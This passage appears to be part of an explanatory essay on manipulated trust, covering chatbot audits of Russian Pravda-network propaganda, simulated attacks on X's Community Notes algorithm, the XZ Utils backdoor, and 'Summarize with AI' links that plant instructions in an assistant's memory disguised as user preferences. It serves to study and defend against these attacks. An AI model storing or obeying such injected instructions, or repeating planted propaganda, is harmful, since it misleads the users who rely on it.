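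*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports content attributed to the Russian state in 18% of responses, and more often when the question was loaded. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization, and found that about one in six supported or amplified the claims. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) gives the highest rate, 57%, but it counts citations of any "state-aligned propaganda", a category broad enough to include Al Jazeera.

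In the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (December 2026), Greene and Shapiro automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for the news-based questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but cited reliable outlets far more often.

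| Audit | Questions about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims, with a third of the prompts written to elicit misinformation | Repeated the claim, at most with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, both famous and obscure | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | False claims, typical users only | Repeated the claim as fact | 15% |
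| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Presented the claim as true | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives in general | Agreed with the narrative | under 10% |

These results are compatible if chatbots answer most questions about Ukraine well but do badly in data voids. Greene and Shapiro's average better estimates how often a user would meet propaganda, while GDI's better shows what an adversary could achieve by choosing the topic. An adversary that invents a story also creates a data void, because nobody has yet had a reason to deny the story.

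### How Community Notes decides whom to believe

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts, have also cited the Pravda sites. Other users rate each note before it appears publicly, and an algorithm uses the ratings to estimate how helpful the note is and to decide whose ratings to count.

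A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. The algorithm therefore looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula. It treats a rating as a number between 0 ("not helpful") and 1 ("helpful"), and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

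μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is the user's leniency, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's political leaning by the note's, fₙ. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. It publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

For example, let μ be 0.17, as in X's data, and take users with leanings of 0.8 and −0.8 who are neither lenient nor strict. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a leaning of 0.8 gets a predicted rating of 0.91 from its own side and −0.37 from the other, which in practice means "not helpful". The algorithm attributes the high ratings to shared politics, so it doesn't publish the note. A neutral note with a helpfulness of 0.6 gets a predicted rating of 0.77 from both sides and is published.

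To filter out unreliable raters, the algorithm also discards all of a user's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the status it gave the notes. Like the scheme in which vehicles rate one another, this filter works only while honest raters shape the consensus.

### Suppressing good notes

Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings so that they would know who rated in bad faith and which notes deserved to appear, neither of which can be determined from X's data. Each simulated data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, with numbers of ratings per note and per rater that resembled those on X.

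In one version, the bad raters independently marked down any note they thought helpful enough to be published. The filter caught them when they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer classified them as unreliable, and the algorithm published only unhelpful notes.

Coordinated raters marked down only helpful notes with one political leaning and rated everything else honestly. They began to do damage when they made up about 5% of raters, and at about 20% they suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side without affecting the other side's notes. When honest raters were polarized or rated mainly one side's notes, coordinated raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with a share as low as 5%.

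The simulation's settings may explain why the filter is weak against selective raters. About 38% of the notes were helpful enough to publish. A rater who marks down all of them agrees with a correct consensus only about 62% of the time, which is below the required two-thirds. A rater who marks down only those with one leaning agrees about 81% of the time and passes easily, provided their other ratings match the consensus.

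Five per cent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 58,000 accounts, but the simulations scattered the bad raters at random over all the notes. A note had 92 ratings on average, and 20% of those is about 18, so a few dozen accounts that all rated the same note might be enough to block it. Truong and colleagues didn't test such a concentrated attack.

### Feigning agreement between opponents

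Coordinated accounts can also try to get a bad note published. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), earlier research found that strategically placed accounts can manipulate the algorithm by faking agreement across party lines. Given the formula, an adversary could do this with two groups of accounts. For some months, one group would rate notes as a typical left-wing user would, and the other as a typical right-wing user would. The algorithm would then assign them leanings of, say, −0.8 and 0.8.

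When both groups rate the partisan note from the example as helpful, only a leaning of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.83 fit their ratings exactly. The real algorithm would produce somewhat less extreme values, and genuine ratings would counteract the fake ones. But these accounts gain more influence than honest users with moderate views, because the algorithm favors notes that users with opposing views agree on. It treats agreement between the two groups as a sign of credibility because they appear to be independent, and the accounts have faked that independence.

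The researchers did not catch a coordinated group doing either of these things on X. Truong and colleagues cite findings that only 8.3% of notes submitted between 2021 and early 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours, and that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Both saboteurs and honest users would produce such figures. In simulations with no bad raters, the algorithm still left around 40% of helpful notes unpublished, and more than 80% when some users were much more lenient than others.

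A sudden drop in published notes from one side would be better evidence of an attack, as Truong and colleagues suggest. Someone outside the system would have to judge which side each note favours, because the algorithm's own estimates of this become less accurate under attack.

X has also changed the system since June 2025, when it released the version that Truong and colleagues tested. According to *Needs More Ratings*, X has tightened the thresholds for publication and, since late 2025, has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Stricter thresholds should make it harder to get a bad note published and easier to block a good one. Accepting fewer ratings helps good notes appear in time, but it could also reduce the number of accounts an adversary needs. *Needs More Ratings* proposes publishing a note once it has evidence that was sufficient for publication in the past.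 This would also speed up publication, but it reuses the existing estimates of raters, including any errors an adversary has introduced.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The attack on XZ Utils took the longest to prepare and came closest to causing serious damage. XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it for many years, almost alone and without pay.

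In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to the XZ project's mailing list. In spring 2022 other unfamiliar names began complaining there. "Jigar Kumar" objected repeatedly to the slow pace and wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin, the maintainer, hand over part of the work. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

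By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March published a release of the software for the first time. Most of the work was useful, but some of it also prepared the attack. In July 2023, for instance, Jia Tan got a public testing service to switch off a feature that the backdoor would later rely on, which made automated tests less likely to reveal the backdoor.

XZ Utils version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden it in files of compressed test data, which look like random bytes to a reviewer. The instructions that unpacked it were not in the public code repository, only in the release archives that Jia Tan prepared and Linux distributors used to build the software. On systems where the remote login program loads part of XZ Utils, the backdoor would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

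In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced this, along with odd error messages he remembered from an earlier test, to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the compromised versions were in test releases of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but had not reached most of the servers that run stable releases.

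Collin accurately judged Jia Tan's skill from real work that he had reviewed himself. But he couldn't tell Jia Tan's intentions from that work, because a saboteur who wanted to become maintainer would have fixed the same small bugs. The enemy in Sobel's model also builds trust by being useful at first.

The complaints made a new maintainer seem urgently needed just when a suitable candidate was available, and they put pressure on the existing maintainer, who was already exhausted. Kumar and Ens left almost no trace online apart from these exchanges, so many investigators suspect that they and Jia Tan belonged to one operation. This remains an inference, and investigators can't tell from the code who wrote it, how many people used the name Jia Tan, or whether they planned the attack from the first contribution.

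The distributors made a mistake similar to the one Microsoft fears with comment sections. They trusted XZ Utils because of its long record, most of which Collin had built, and they extended that trust to whoever prepared the next release. Jia Tan and others also pressed the distributors to adopt the new version quickly.

### What the attackers falsified and what gave them away

| | What the adversary falsified | How long it lasted | What exposed it, or could |
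|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" links | The assistant's stored estimate, disguised as the user's preference | Unmeasured; potentially until the user deletes the entry | The instruction is readable in the link |
| Pravda network | The number of independent outlets behind a claim | The sites have operated since 2022; any effect on models is unmeasured | Sheer volume, shared administration and citations in chatbot answers |
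| Community Notes (simulated) | Ratings and raters' political leanings | As long as the raters keep matching the consensus | A drop in published notes from one side |
| XZ Utils | A contributor's motives, apparent demand for a new maintainer, and the contents of the release archives | More than two years of preparation and 34 days in released software | A half-second delay in logging in |

The attackers needed very different amounts of time to do harm. A note that appears a day late misses most of the people who will see the post, so delaying it briefly is almost as effective as suppressing it permanently. The backdoor had to survive until it reached stable releases, which would have taken months. The Pravda network doesn't need to stay hidden, because chatbots still cite it when they find nothing better, even though everybody who studies it knows what it is.

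Jia Tan had made the evidence that reviewers normally check, including the test results and the public code, look sound, but had not hidden the backdoor's effect on login time. Freund, who was not investigating Jia Tan, measured that effect. His measurement was useful because it didn't depend on anything Jia Tan controlled. The Community Notes filter, by contrast, evaluates raters against a consensus that they help to form.

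These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that someone noticed. If the XZ Utils backdoor had run half a second faster, it might have gone undetected, and people might still regard the attacker as a capable maintainer who joined a volunteer project when it needed help.

Repairing the damage from these attacks depended on what records people had. The history of the XZ code attributes every change to a contributor, so programmers could review everything Jia Tan had submitted, there and elsewhere. They found a suspicious change from 2021 in another project, libarchive, and reversed it. X publishes its note ratings, so researchers can recalculate the status of old notes without the ratings from a suspect group of accounts. An assistant that has stored the statement that a company is a trusted source has no comparable record to check unless it also stored the fact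 that the statement came from a link.
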